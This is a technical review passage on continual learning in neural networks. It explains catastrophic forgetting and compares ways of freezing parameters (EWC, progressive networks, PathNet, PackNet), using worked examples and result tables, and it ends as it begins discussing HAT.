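# Freezing subnetworks after each task in modular neural networks: remaining capacity and interference between tasks

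## Learning tasks in sequence and the reason to freeze parts of a network

Continual learning is the training of one neural network on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between simple units. Ordinary training adjusts all the parameters to fit the current data. When training moves to a new task, performance on the earlier task often drops sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to retrain the whole network periodically on all the data, old and new, because a quick update on the new data alone does not work.

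Parameter isolation methods give each task its own trainable parameters and freeze them after training on that task. Later tasks can still build on what the frozen parameters compute, but further training cannot change those parameters.

### How a second task overwrites the first

A network with two weights can show the mechanism. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Task A requires the output 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the error times the input on that weight. Both inputs are 1 in task A, so the two weights rise equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the required output of 2.

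Training then switches to task B. The network's output for (1, 0) is 1, but the target is 3. Only $w_1$ affects this output, so $w_1$ increases to 3 while $w_2$ stays at 1. This solves task B, but it also changes the output for task A's input from 1 + 1 = 2 to 3 + 1 = 4. This is an example of interference, which is harm that one task does to another through shared parameters or features.

The error on B contains no term for A, so nothing kept gradient descent from changing the weight that A needed. The network was large enough for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) solve both, and gradient descent reaches them if examples of A and B alternate during training. The same holds for networks of realistic size. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both when their examples are interleaved.

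In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data. Pretrained language models also forget earlier tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on four text-classification tasks in turn, and accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points.

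However, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions undergo plain sequential training by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). This result depends on a combination of conditions, including the use of a large pretrained model, and forgetting returned when the experimenters removed any one of them. The case for freezing is therefore weaker in some current settings than the older literature suggests, though *MSSR* (2026) still describes forgetting as a frequent result of training large language models on one task after another.

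### Stability, plasticity and three kinds of remedy

Stability is a network's ability to retain what it has already learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn a new task well. The two trade off against each other. In the two-weight example, unrestricted training on B was fully plastic but ruined performance on A. Freezing both weights after training on A would have been fully stable, but the output for B would have stayed at 1.

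De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, sort the remedies into replay, regularization (penalties on change) and parameter isolation. Replay trains the network on a mix of new-task data and examples of old tasks, which are either stored or produced by a generative model. This approximates the interleaved training that would have found (3, −1). Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, list its drawbacks as the growing store of old samples, the extra computation and, in fields such as healthcare, privacy. *MSSR* nonetheless describes replay as particularly practical for large language models, because penalties require estimating the importance of billions of weights and isolation complicates deployment.

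Penalty methods leave every weight trainable but make it costly to move the ones that matter to old tasks. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. While the network trains on task B, EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \tfrac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i})^2$$

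Here $L_B$ is the error on B, $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of training on A, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sensitive the network's answers on A are to weight $i$. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where A depends on it more.

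Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. Plain training lost the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected it better but restricted the weights too much to learn the second. EWC retained the first task and learned the second. Its protection is still a compromise, as the two-weight network shows. Task A is equally sensitive to both weights, so $F$ is 1 for each, and with $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error as the loss, training on B stops at (2, 1). The outputs are then 3 for A and 2 for B, each wrong by 1. The exact solution needs $w_2$ to fall as $w_1$ rises, but EWC penalizes each weight's movement separately. It ignores interactions between parameters because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022) note in *An Introduction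 to Lifelong Supervised Learning*.

Isolation fixes a weight in place instead of pulling it back toward its old value. Suppose that task A ignores $w_1$ and trains only $w_2$, which settles at 2 and is then frozen. Task B trains $w_1$ to 3, and $w_1$ is frozen too. Both tasks are solved exactly, and later training can't change either solution, but there are no weights left to train for a third task.

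### A small network to fix the terms

A module is a small network, such as a group of image filters or a block of neurons, that can be switched on or off as a unit inside a larger network. In a simple example, a network has three layers with four modules in each. Each module has 100 parameters, so the network has 1,200 in total, not counting a small separate output layer for each task. Each layer adds up the outputs of its active modules and passes the sum to the next layer. Real methods divide larger networks, but parameters are counted in the same way.

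A path is the set of modules, layer by layer, that one task uses. The rule that selects the active modules is what Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, call a routing function; it can be fixed by hand or learned. Suppose that tasks A and B take these paths:

| Layer | Path of task A | Path of task B | Free after both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | modules 1 and 2 | modules 1 and 2, both frozen | modules 3 and 4 |
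| 2 | modules 1 and 2 | module 2, frozen; module 3, new | module 4 |
| 3 | modules 1 and 2 | modules 3 and 4, both new | none |

Free parameters are those not frozen after an earlier task, so a new task can still train them. Unless stated otherwise, capacity means their share of the whole network. It starts at 100%, falls to 50% when task A's six modules are frozen, and to 25% after task B, which reuses three frozen modules and trains three free ones.

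A layer or a whole network is saturated when it has almost no free parameters left. Layer 3 is already saturated although a quarter of the network is free, so a single figure for capacity can miss a bottleneck in one layer. New modules in layers 1 and 2 could learn a third task, but their output would have to pass through layer 3 modules trained only on A or B.

A subnetwork is any subset of a network's modules, units or weights that computes the answer for one task, and a path is one kind of subnetwork. A mask records which parts are in the subnetwork as a list of zeros and ones. In the small network, a mask over modules would be 1100 for task A in every layer, and 0011 for task B in layer 3. Strictly, a mask covers individual units or weights, so the full mask repeats each digit for every unit or weight in that module. Progressive networks and PathNet freeze whole modules, whereas PackNet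 and HAT work on single weights or units, so one task can use 30 of a module's 100 weights and leave the other 70 free.

### Task labels at test time

A stored mask is useful only if something selects the right one. In task-incremental learning the network is told at test time which task an input belongs to. In class-incremental learning it must work this out by itself. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, illustrate the difference with ten handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. In the task-incremental version the network has to decide, for example, whether an image known to come from the first task is a 0 or a 1. In the class-incremental version it has to choose among all ten digits. (In a third setting, domain-incremental learning, the label is missing but the network does not need it, because every task has the same set of answers.)

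A method that works well when the network is told the task can fail when the network has to infer it. In those 2019 experiments, EWC averaged 98.64% in the first setting and 20.01% in the second, while plain sequential training scored 87.19% and 19.90%. A network that recognised only the two digits of the last task would score about 20%. Replay with generated images still reached 90.79% in the second setting. Five years later, van de Ven and colleagues reported that penalty methods often struggle to separate classes from different tasks.

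A more basic difficulty with isolation is that the network needs the right mask for each task, even when the frozen weights are intact. In the two-weight network, the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2 with A's mask, but it gives 5 with both weights active because the output then includes a weight that A never used. Isolation methods therefore belong by default to the task-incremental setting, where the task is given with each input. In other settings they need a separate procedure to identify the task, which is itself a class-incremental problem because the network must distinguish categories that it was never trained on together.

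### Measuring what a network keeps and gains

The standard measures all come from one table of test results. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy, in the form that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave it, is the mean over all tasks at the end of the sequence:

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

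It says little about how a network came by its score. A network that keeps its first task perfectly and learns nothing of the second has the same average as one that does the reverse. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measured forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy a task ever had to its final accuracy:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

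Forward transfer is the gain or loss on a new task that comes from having learned earlier ones. Definitions vary. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested each task before any training on it and compared the result with that of an untrained network. For isolation methods the more useful version is that of *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), which compares accuracy just after training on a task with $a^{\text{ind}}_j$, the accuracy of an independent network trained on that task alone:

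$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(a_{j,j} - a^{\text{ind}}_j\big)$$

Many papers also report backward transfer, the average of $a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}$ over the earlier tasks, which is negative when a network forgets. A comparison in *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning* (2023), on a sequence of 20 image-recognition tasks, shows how differently the families can behave:

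| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 16.32 | −49.53 | +4.23 |
| Replay of stored examples | 44.20 | −20.31 | +4.35 |
| Penalty (an online form of EWC) | 49.45 | −2.62 | −7.20 |
| Isolation (WSN, a subnetwork method) | 61.02 | 0 | +1.88 |

The penalty removed most of the forgetting, but the network learned new tasks less well. Isolation has zero forgetting by construction, because $a_{T,j}$ must equal $a_{j,j}$ if nothing on task $j$'s path can change. Any harm from the method therefore has to appear in how well the network learns later tasks.

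Pandey's experiment with BERT shows how large that harm can be. Training the whole network on four tasks in sequence led to 19.9 points of forgetting and a final average accuracy of 64.5%. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a small set of added weights, shared by all four tasks, cut forgetting to 0.6 points but lowered final average accuracy to 59.5%. Adding the forgotten points back implies that the fully trained network averaged roughly 79% just after learning each task and the mostly frozen one about 60%, so the latter forgot little partly because it had learned less. EWC forgot 15.5 points in separate runs and had the highest final average accuracy, 67.0%.

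### Protection paid for in capacity

A frozen part of a network cannot be overwritten, but it is no longer available for training. In a network of fixed size, each task that uses new parameters leaves fewer for the next. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) states that isolating parameters gives maximum stability until too few free ones remain, after which plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, falls or disappears. In experiments in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (2023), methods that freeze a subnetwork for each task did progressively worse on later tasks when the tasks were dissimilar. The problem was less serious when the tasks were similar.

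Freezing also prevents earlier tasks from improving. A later task may produce a better feature detector, but an earlier task with a fixed mask and frozen weights cannot use it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly warns against confusing stability with immutability, because accumulating constraints without a way to relax obsolete ones does not amount to lifelong learning.

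How quickly a network runs out of capacity depends on how many frozen modules each new task can reuse. In the small network, task B used six modules but added only three to the frozen set, because the other three were already frozen after task A and also worked for B. If B had been unable to reuse any of A's modules, it would have needed all six remaining modules, and the network would have been full after two tasks.

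## Freezing whole modules: progressive networks and PathNet

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu et al., 2016) gives each task a complete new network, called a column, and freezes it when training on that task ends. Because each task adds new parameters, the system never runs out of trainable parameters. PathNet (2017) instead keeps one network of fixed size and searches for the modules that each task should use.

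### One new column per task

The first task trains an ordinary network, which becomes column 1. The second task gets column 2, with fresh random weights. Column 2 receives the same input as column 1, and each of its layers above the first also receives the output of the layer below in column 1. These side connections have trainable weights of their own. In general, layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

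$$h_i^{(k)} = f\Big(W_i^{(k)}\,h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_i^{(k:j)}\,h_{i-1}^{(j)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the list of outputs of that layer, $W_i^{(k)}$ holds the column's own weights, and $U_i^{(k:j)}$ holds the weights of the side connections from column $j$. The function $f$ is a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Training on task $k$ changes only $W^{(k)}$ and the side-connection weights $U^{(k:j)}$ into column $k$.

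Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so an old column keeps its inputs and outputs after freezing, as well as its weights. Frozen weights alone would not ensure this, because a frozen layer's outputs can still change if something below it changes. The new column can reuse an old feature without relearning it, or shrink the side weights of a feature that does not help.

Rusu and colleagues tested the design with reinforcement learning on Atari video games and 3D mazes, where it did better than the usual approach of pretraining a network and then fine-tuning it (continuing to train the same weights on the new task). They measured how sensitive the trained network was to features in different layers and found that transfer took place in both the early layers, which process the image, and the late layers, which control the player's actions.

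The price is growth. The number of units rises in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of parameters rises with its square, because column $k$ needs side connections from all $k-1$ columns before it. (Sodhani and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which is true of the columns without their side connections.)

Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained twelve columns to control a robot, each with 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 400 units and 8 outputs. Excluding biases, each column has 338,800 weights. Full side connections from one earlier column would add 323,200. The twelfth column would need about 3.6 million side weights, over ten times as many as its own, and the whole network would have 21.3 million side weights against 4.1 million in the columns.

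Much of the new capacity is also wasted. Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used its own units less, and more sparsely, than the columns before it. So although a progressive network always has free parameters for the next task, it freezes many that the current task hardly needed. Using smaller columns for later tasks would reduce this waste, but someone would have to choose their sizes in advance.

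### Progressive networks on longer sequences

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared progressive networks with a simple alternative that fine-tunes one network from task to task and saves a copy after each. Later training cannot overwrite the saved copies, so this method has no forgetting either. They measured forward transfer as the area between a method's learning curve and that of a network trained from scratch, scaled so that 0 means no gain and 1 means complete success from the first step.

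| Task sequence | Forward transfer, progressive | Forward transfer, saved copies | Final success rate, progressive | Final success rate, saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 robot-arm tasks (10 tasks, twice) | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 10 modes of Space Invaders | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 7 modes of Freeway | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

Starting from the old weights worked far better than reading from frozen columns on variants of a single game. It also took less storage, because it requires saving only one ordinary network per task. On the robot tasks, starting from the old weights hurt learning, while the progressive network learned almost as fast as a network trained from scratch. The progressive network had slightly higher final success, but the results varied too widely for that difference to mean much.

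Transfer may be weak because the original side connections are always active. Kushawaha and colleagues argue that a new column has to absorb features from every earlier column, including unrelated ones, which act as noise and can slow learning or lower the final result. In their design, each side connection passes through a narrow bottleneck of $r$ numbers, which reduces a 400-by-400 block from 160,000 weights to $800r$, or 6,400 if $r$ is 8. Each connection also has a gate, a trainable multiplier between 0 and 1, which training can push toward 0 when the earlier column isn't useful.

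In tests on twelve simulated robot tasks, the gated version learned every task after the first faster than the original progressive network and separately trained networks did. The number of side connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks, though each connection is much smaller. Malagón and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each new module only the final outputs of earlier modules, not their hidden layers, so all modules are the same size regardless of how many came before. The original progressive network is still used, for instance in *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026).

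### PathNet: searching a fixed grid of modules

In a progressive network, the designer decides in advance which old parts feed into which new ones. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) uses an evolutionary search instead. The search keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones and makes small random changes to the copies.

The search takes place in a grid of $L$ layers with $M$ modules each. A path may use at most $N$ different modules per layer. As in the small network of the previous section, each layer sums the outputs of its active modules, and every task has its own output layer.

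Their smallest experiment used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with $L = 3$, $M = 10$, $N = 3$ and 20 neurons in each module. A path is then a table of nine module numbers, three for each layer. The same number may appear twice in a layer, in which case the path has fewer than three modules there. This allows 175 combinations per layer and more than five million paths in all. The search starts with 64 of them, drawn at random, and repeats these steps:

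1. Pick two of the 64 paths at random.
2. Train each in turn by gradient descent on 50 batches of 16 images. The share of images that it classifies correctly during this training is its fitness.
3. Overwrite the path with the lower fitness with a copy of the other one. This is known as tournament selection.
4. Mutate the copy. Each entry in its table has a probability of $1/(N \times L)$ of changing, by the addition of a random whole number from −2 to 2.

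With nine entries, the last step selects an average of one entry per copy. The selected number moves by at most two, so the replacement is a near neighbour in the same layer. Fernando and colleagues chose this limit to encourage related functions to develop close together in the grid.

Step 3 copies only the list of modules, not their weights. All paths that run through a module share its weights, so training one path also changes any path that overlaps with it. As copies of a good path spread, its modules receive more of the training, and the population gradually converges on one path. The early layers converge first, while the search keeps trying and training many different modules in the final layer for longer.

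For games, 64 parallel copies of the learning program, called workers, each evaluate one path. A worker plays ten episodes with its path and adds up the rewards. It then compares its total with those of 20 other workers chosen at random. If any of them did better, it replaces its path with a mutated copy of the best path among them. Otherwise, it keeps its own path and tests it again.

### Why paths have a maximum size

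Fernando and colleagues explain that without the cap of $N$ modules per layer, evolution would enlarge the path until it covered the whole network. A larger path has more parameters to train, which raises its fitness, and the fitness score does not penalize size.

With a single task, this would do little harm beyond the extra computation, but in a sequence the first task would freeze everything and leave no modules for later tasks to train. The cap therefore also limits how many modules each task can freeze. In a network with four modules per layer, a cap of two guarantees that the first task leaves at least half of each layer free. The cap also keeps the computation per example constant when the grid gets wider.

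But the budget is crude, because Fernando and colleagues set it by hand, at three to five modules, and it is the same for easy and hard tasks. Their explanation for limiting the number of modules also suggests that evolution will tend to use most of the budget whether or not the task needs it.

### Freezing one path and resetting the rest

When training on the first task ends, PathNet freezes every module on the best path. It resets the parameters of all other modules to random values and starts a new random population of paths for the second task. New paths may include frozen modules. To perform the first task again, the network runs the first path with the first task's output layer.

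In its new path, a frozen module may have to process inputs unlike any it received before. It receives the sum of the outputs of all active modules below it, and that sum may now include modules trained only on the second task. This cannot happen in a progressive network, because the old columns never receive input from the new one.

Fernando and colleagues report that without the reset, transfer was no better than with fine-tuning, though they give no figures for this comparison. By the end of the first task, the losing candidates have trained modules outside the winning path on that task. The reset discards these trained weights so that the second task can start fresh in those modules. This doesn't affect the first task, which does not use them.

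Later work makes it more plausible that previously trained weights can do this much damage. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained a simulated robot arm to push an object past a wall. A new network reached a success rate close to 1, but the same network failed completely if it had first learned to sweep an object into a hole. Freezing can't explain that failure, because all the weights were free to change, and neither can a shortage of parameters. Four published remedies for loss of plasticity left the success rate far below that of a new network.

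In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, resetting was necessary but not always sufficient. They also tried variants of Progress & Compress, a 2018 method in which a network for the current task uses features from a second network that stores the old knowledge. Every variant failed on the second task without a reset. Resetting alone still gave poor results, and the second task succeeded only when they also removed the connection to the old features.

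PathNet's two versions treat the frozen path differently. In the image experiments, a new path can leave out every frozen module, but in the game experiments, the first task's path stays active alongside the new one throughout training on the second task. The game version therefore has less protection against old features that interfere with learning the new task, and is closer to a progressive network.

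### Results on pairs of image tasks

In the MNIST experiment, each task was to tell two digits apart, such as 5 and 6, in images with heavy random noise. Fernando and colleagues counted the generations needed to reach 99.8% accuracy on both tasks of a pair, where one generation is the evaluation of two paths. PathNet took 167 on average, and training a separate network from scratch for each task took 195. Fine-tuning one network, which started the second task with the weights learned on the first, was slower than training from scratch and took 229.

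These totals include the first task, on which there was nothing to transfer. Each of the two controls also trained a single fixed path of the maximum size, with no path search. Some of the 28 generations that PathNet saved over training from scratch may therefore come from the search rather than from transfer from the first task to the second.

The second experiment used CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The grid was larger, with 20 modules per layer, of which a path could use up to five. Training stopped after 500 generations.

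| Task | Accuracy when learned first (%) | Accuracy when learned second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR photographs | 35.3 | 39.8 |

This experiment compares PathNet only with itself, which removes the advantage of the search and gives clearer evidence of transfer. But the accuracies are very low. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that a fully connected network of this size generally cannot do well on these images, so the figures show faster early learning but give little evidence of final performance. The experiment also has no fine-tuning control, so it is unclear whether freezing a path was any better than continuing to train the old weights.

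### Results on pairs of games

For Atari, the grid had four layers of ten modules, and a path could typically use four modules per layer. The network first learned Pong, River Raid or Seaquest and then one of twelve other games, for a total of 36 pairs. The score for each pair is the area under the learning curve on the second game, divided by the same area for a fixed path trained from scratch. A score above 1 means faster learning. Three games in Labyrinth, a 3D environment, give six more pairs, which are scored the same way.

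The first two rows of the table give the published averages and the number of slowdowns in the published scores. The last row shows the averages recalculated without the pair on which PathNet did best.

| | Atari, fine-tuning | Atari, PathNet | Labyrinth, fine-tuning | Labyrinth, PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Pairs slower than from scratch | 16 of 36 | 11 of 36 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
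| Average without PathNet's best pair | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

PathNet still has an advantage over fine-tuning on Atari, but a smaller one. Its result was unusually high on Robotank after River Raid, where it scored 6.86 times the normal score and fine-tuning scored 4.75 times. PathNet did worst on Star Gunner, scoring between a quarter and a half of the normal score whichever game came first. Fine-tuning also did badly on Star Gunner after River Raid and Seaquest, but after Pong it scored 0.95 against PathNet's 0.50.

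The Labyrinth average depends on one pair of games. After a game of collecting apples and avoiding lemons, PathNet scored 2.95 on a game where the player must accept a small penalty to reach a larger reward. On the other five pairs, PathNet was on average slower than training from scratch, and fine-tuning beat it on four of them. Both methods slowed learning on a game of tag around a chasm, where PathNet scored 0.85 and 0.53. The Labyrinth version could also copy the weights of useful modules into other modules of the same layer, so it isn't a pure test of the basic algorithm.

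All these scores come from the best run of a search over settings. For Atari, Fernando and colleagues plot learning curves for the best five of 243 PathNet settings and the best five of 45 control runs. The best results from a larger set tend to be higher even if the methods are equally good. One Labyrinth test avoids this problem by averaging over all 243 settings, and PathNet did better there than both controls. But that test covered a single game, learned for either the first or second time, so it is stronger evidence that searching for paths helps than that PathNet can carry knowledge from one game to another.

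### Overlap between paths did not predict the speedup

On the MNIST pairs, Fernando and colleagues found no correlation between the speedup on the second task and the reuse of modules from the first, though one would expect one if the second task gains from frozen modules. They measured reuse by counting how many modules of the first task's path were present in the population of paths at the end of the second task.

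They think PathNet finds a suitable amount of overlap for each pair of tasks. Pairs with related features share many modules, unrelated pairs share few, and both kinds of pair perform well. They note that fine-tuning was slower than training from scratch on these tasks, so they would not expect more overlap to help in general.

The same result could also mean that reuse hardly matters and the speedup comes from searching over paths. The Labyrinth results offer some support for this, since PathNet scored 1.25 and 1.10 on two of the three games when learning from scratch, though it scored −0.51 on the third, the chasm game. Deciding between the two explanations would require varying the overlap by hand for the same pair of tasks and comparing the learning speeds. The MNIST experiment only measured the overlap that evolution produced.

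### Two tasks never fill the grid

Each PathNet experiment trains on only two tasks in sequence, which Sodhani and colleagues name as a limitation. A path can freeze at most 9 of 30 modules on MNIST, 15 of 60 on CIFAR or SVHN, and 16 of 40 on Atari in the usual configuration. The second task therefore always began with at least 60% of the modules free, and no third task was trained with the modules that remained after the second.

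A third Atari game could have left PathNet short of free modules. If the first two paths had each used the full allowance of four modules per layer without overlapping, eight of the ten modules in every layer would have been frozen. The third path would then have had only two free modules per layer, and any others it used would have been frozen.

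## Freezing individual weights and units: PackNet, HAT and learned subnetworks

PathNet freezes a whole module even when a task needs only some of its weights. In the small network of twelve modules, six were frozen after task A. If task A needed only 30 of the 100 weights in each of those six, freezing only those 180 weights would have left 85% of the network's 1,200 weights free instead of 50%, and every module would still have had free weights.

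Trained networks contain many weights they can do without. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) trained half the weights of an image-recognition network to tell car models apart, then removed 90% of that half. After some retraining, the error rate was 17.84%, up from 15.75% before the removal. The task's own weights then made up only 5% of the network, though the task also used weights frozen after an earlier one.

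Smaller units require a longer mask because each unit needs one bit, so a mask grows from 12 bits for twelve modules to 1,200 bits for their 1,200 weights. Networks usually store each weight in 32 bits, so a mask over weights adds about 3% to the size of the network for every task.

### PackNet: train, prune, retrain and freeze

Pruning means removing weights from a trained network by setting them to zero. Its usual purpose is to make networks smaller, but Mallya and Lazebnik use it to free weights for the next task. For each task, PackNet repeats these steps:

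1. Train all free weights on the task. Weights frozen after earlier tasks contribute to the output but do not change.
2. In each layer, sort the newly trained weights by absolute size and set a fixed share of them to zero, starting with the smallest. The share is usually 50% or 75%.
3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors and store a mask of the weights that the task uses. The pruned weights are free for the next task.

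Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate this with a single filter, a small grid of weights that the network moves across an image to detect a pattern. The filter has 25 weights, and training on task 1 sets them all. Pruning removes 15, and PackNet freezes the other 10. Task 2 trains the 15 pruned weights, and a second round of pruning removes 5 of them. Task 2 keeps the remaining 10 and also uses the 10 from task 1, so it runs on 20. The last 5 weights go to task 3, which runs on all 25.

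Step 2 assumes that small weights matter little because they contribute little to the output. Removing many at once still raises the error, so step 3 is essential at high pruning ratios. At a 50% pruning ratio, the bird, car and flower tasks that Mallya and Lazebnik added ended with a lower error than before pruning. They suggest that having fewer weights reduced overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images. With pruning and retraining, the procedure took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

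After the first task, PackNet freezes the parameters that are not connection weights, such as biases (constants added to each unit's input), and all later tasks share them. Giving each task its own biases changed the error by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

### One label per weight instead of a mask per task

In PackNet, each task must use every weight frozen after earlier tasks. Task 3, for example, uses the weights frozen after tasks 1 and 2 as well as its own. A weight first used by task $K$ is therefore in the masks of task $K$ and all later tasks.

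This makes it possible to rebuild every mask from one label per weight, the number of the task it was assigned to. To run task 3, the network switches on all weights labelled 1, 2 or 3. With $N$ tasks, a label takes $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up, while separate masks would take $N$ bits per weight. Free weights need no separate label because they are zero and so don't affect any task.

For four tasks, the labels take two bits per weight, 1/16 of the usual 32. In Mallya and Lazebnik's largest network, they added about 34 MB to the original 537 MB. The space saved by using labels instead of separate masks grows with the number of tasks. For a hundred tasks, labels need 7 bits per weight, while separate masks need 100, more than three times the space taken by the weights themselves.

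Applying a mask adds almost no computation, but the network cannot perform all its tasks in one pass. A filter's output depends on which of its weights are switched on, and later layers cannot separate the contributions of different tasks. To get both a bird label and a flower label for the same photograph, the network has to run twice, once with each task's mask.

### Birds, cars and flowers in one network

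The main experiment started from VGG-16, a 2014 image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mallya and Lazebnik pruned it by 50% or 75%, then trained it in turn to classify 200 classes of birds, 196 of cars and 102 of flowers. After each new task, they pruned 75% of the weights trained for it. The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong.

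| Task | New output layer only | Separate networks | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet, ImageNet pruned 50% | PackNet, ImageNet pruned 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 28.42 | 39.23 | 29.33 | 30.87 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 22.57 | 30.42 | 25.72 | 24.95 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 13.97 | 22.97 | 18.08 | 15.75 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 8.65 | 15.21 | 10.09 | 9.75 |
| Total size (MB) | 562 | 2,173 | 562 | 595 | 595 |

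Training only a new output layer leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged but fails on cars, because the features that distinguish ImageNet's classes are not enough to tell similar car models apart. Learning without Forgetting, a 2016 method, changes all the weights while training the network to preserve its original outputs on the new images, and it raised the ImageNet error by almost 11 points. With 75% pruning, PackNet came within 1.1 to 2.4 points of separate networks on the three new tasks and used just over a quarter of their storage.

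The two PackNet columns show the trade-off in freeing weights for later tasks. Pruning 75% of the weights after training on ImageNet, instead of 50%, raised ImageNet error by another 1.5 points but lowered the error on cars by 2.3. The designer has to choose the pruning rate before the later tasks arrive. The results are averaged over all six orders of the three tasks, which hides that tasks had higher error when they came later and had fewer free weights.

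PackNet also worked for a much larger second task, recognizing 365 kinds of scene from 1.8 million photographs. When 75% of the weights were pruned after training on ImageNet, the scene error was 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network. A network trained on both datasets at once had a slightly lower error on scenes (45.98%) but a higher error on ImageNet (33.49%, compared with PackNet's 30.87%).

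VGG-16 is unusually inefficient, with about 140 million parameters, so it might have been an easy case for pruning. Mallya and Lazebnik repeated the first experiment, with 50% pruning, on ResNet-50 (27 million parameters) and DenseNet-121 (8.6 million). ImageNet error rose by only 0.45 points on ResNet-50 and 0.04 on DenseNet-121. Error on birds and cars was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with separate networks. Error on flowers was slightly lower, perhaps because a full network overfits such a small dataset.

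All these networks were trained on ImageNet before the first pruning, so each new task could use a rich set of frozen features. *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning* notes that PackNet depends heavily on the quality of this starting network. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about task sequences that start from random weights.

### Pruning whole filters freed too little

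Mallya and Lazebnik also tried removing entire filters. An advantage is that old filters never take input from new ones, so their outputs stay the same and one pass through the network can serve every task. To choose the filters, they estimated how much removing each one would raise the error on ImageNet.

They could remove only about 30% of VGG-16's filters before accuracy on ImageNet fell substantially. The table compares the errors after adding a single task.

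| Task | New output layer only | 30% of filters pruned | 50% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.70 | 29.33 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 35.73 | 24.23 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 34.78 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 13.31 | 8.79 |

(The last figure for cars is probably a mistake, since Mallya and Lazebnik elsewhere give 16.00% for the same case. Either value is far below 34.78%.)

The location of the free parameters mattered as well as their number. Of the 4,000 filters removed, 3,730 came from the fully connected layers near the output and only 270 from the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. A separate test showed that new tasks gain most from free weights in the convolutional layers. The two methods freed different amounts and ranked importance differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size. It does show that pruning a finished network filter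 by filter may leave little room for a second task.

### HAT: learning which units to use

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) introduces HAT, which also works with whole units (neurons or filters). But HAT chooses the units while it trains the weights, so the network can concentrate each task in a few units from the start.

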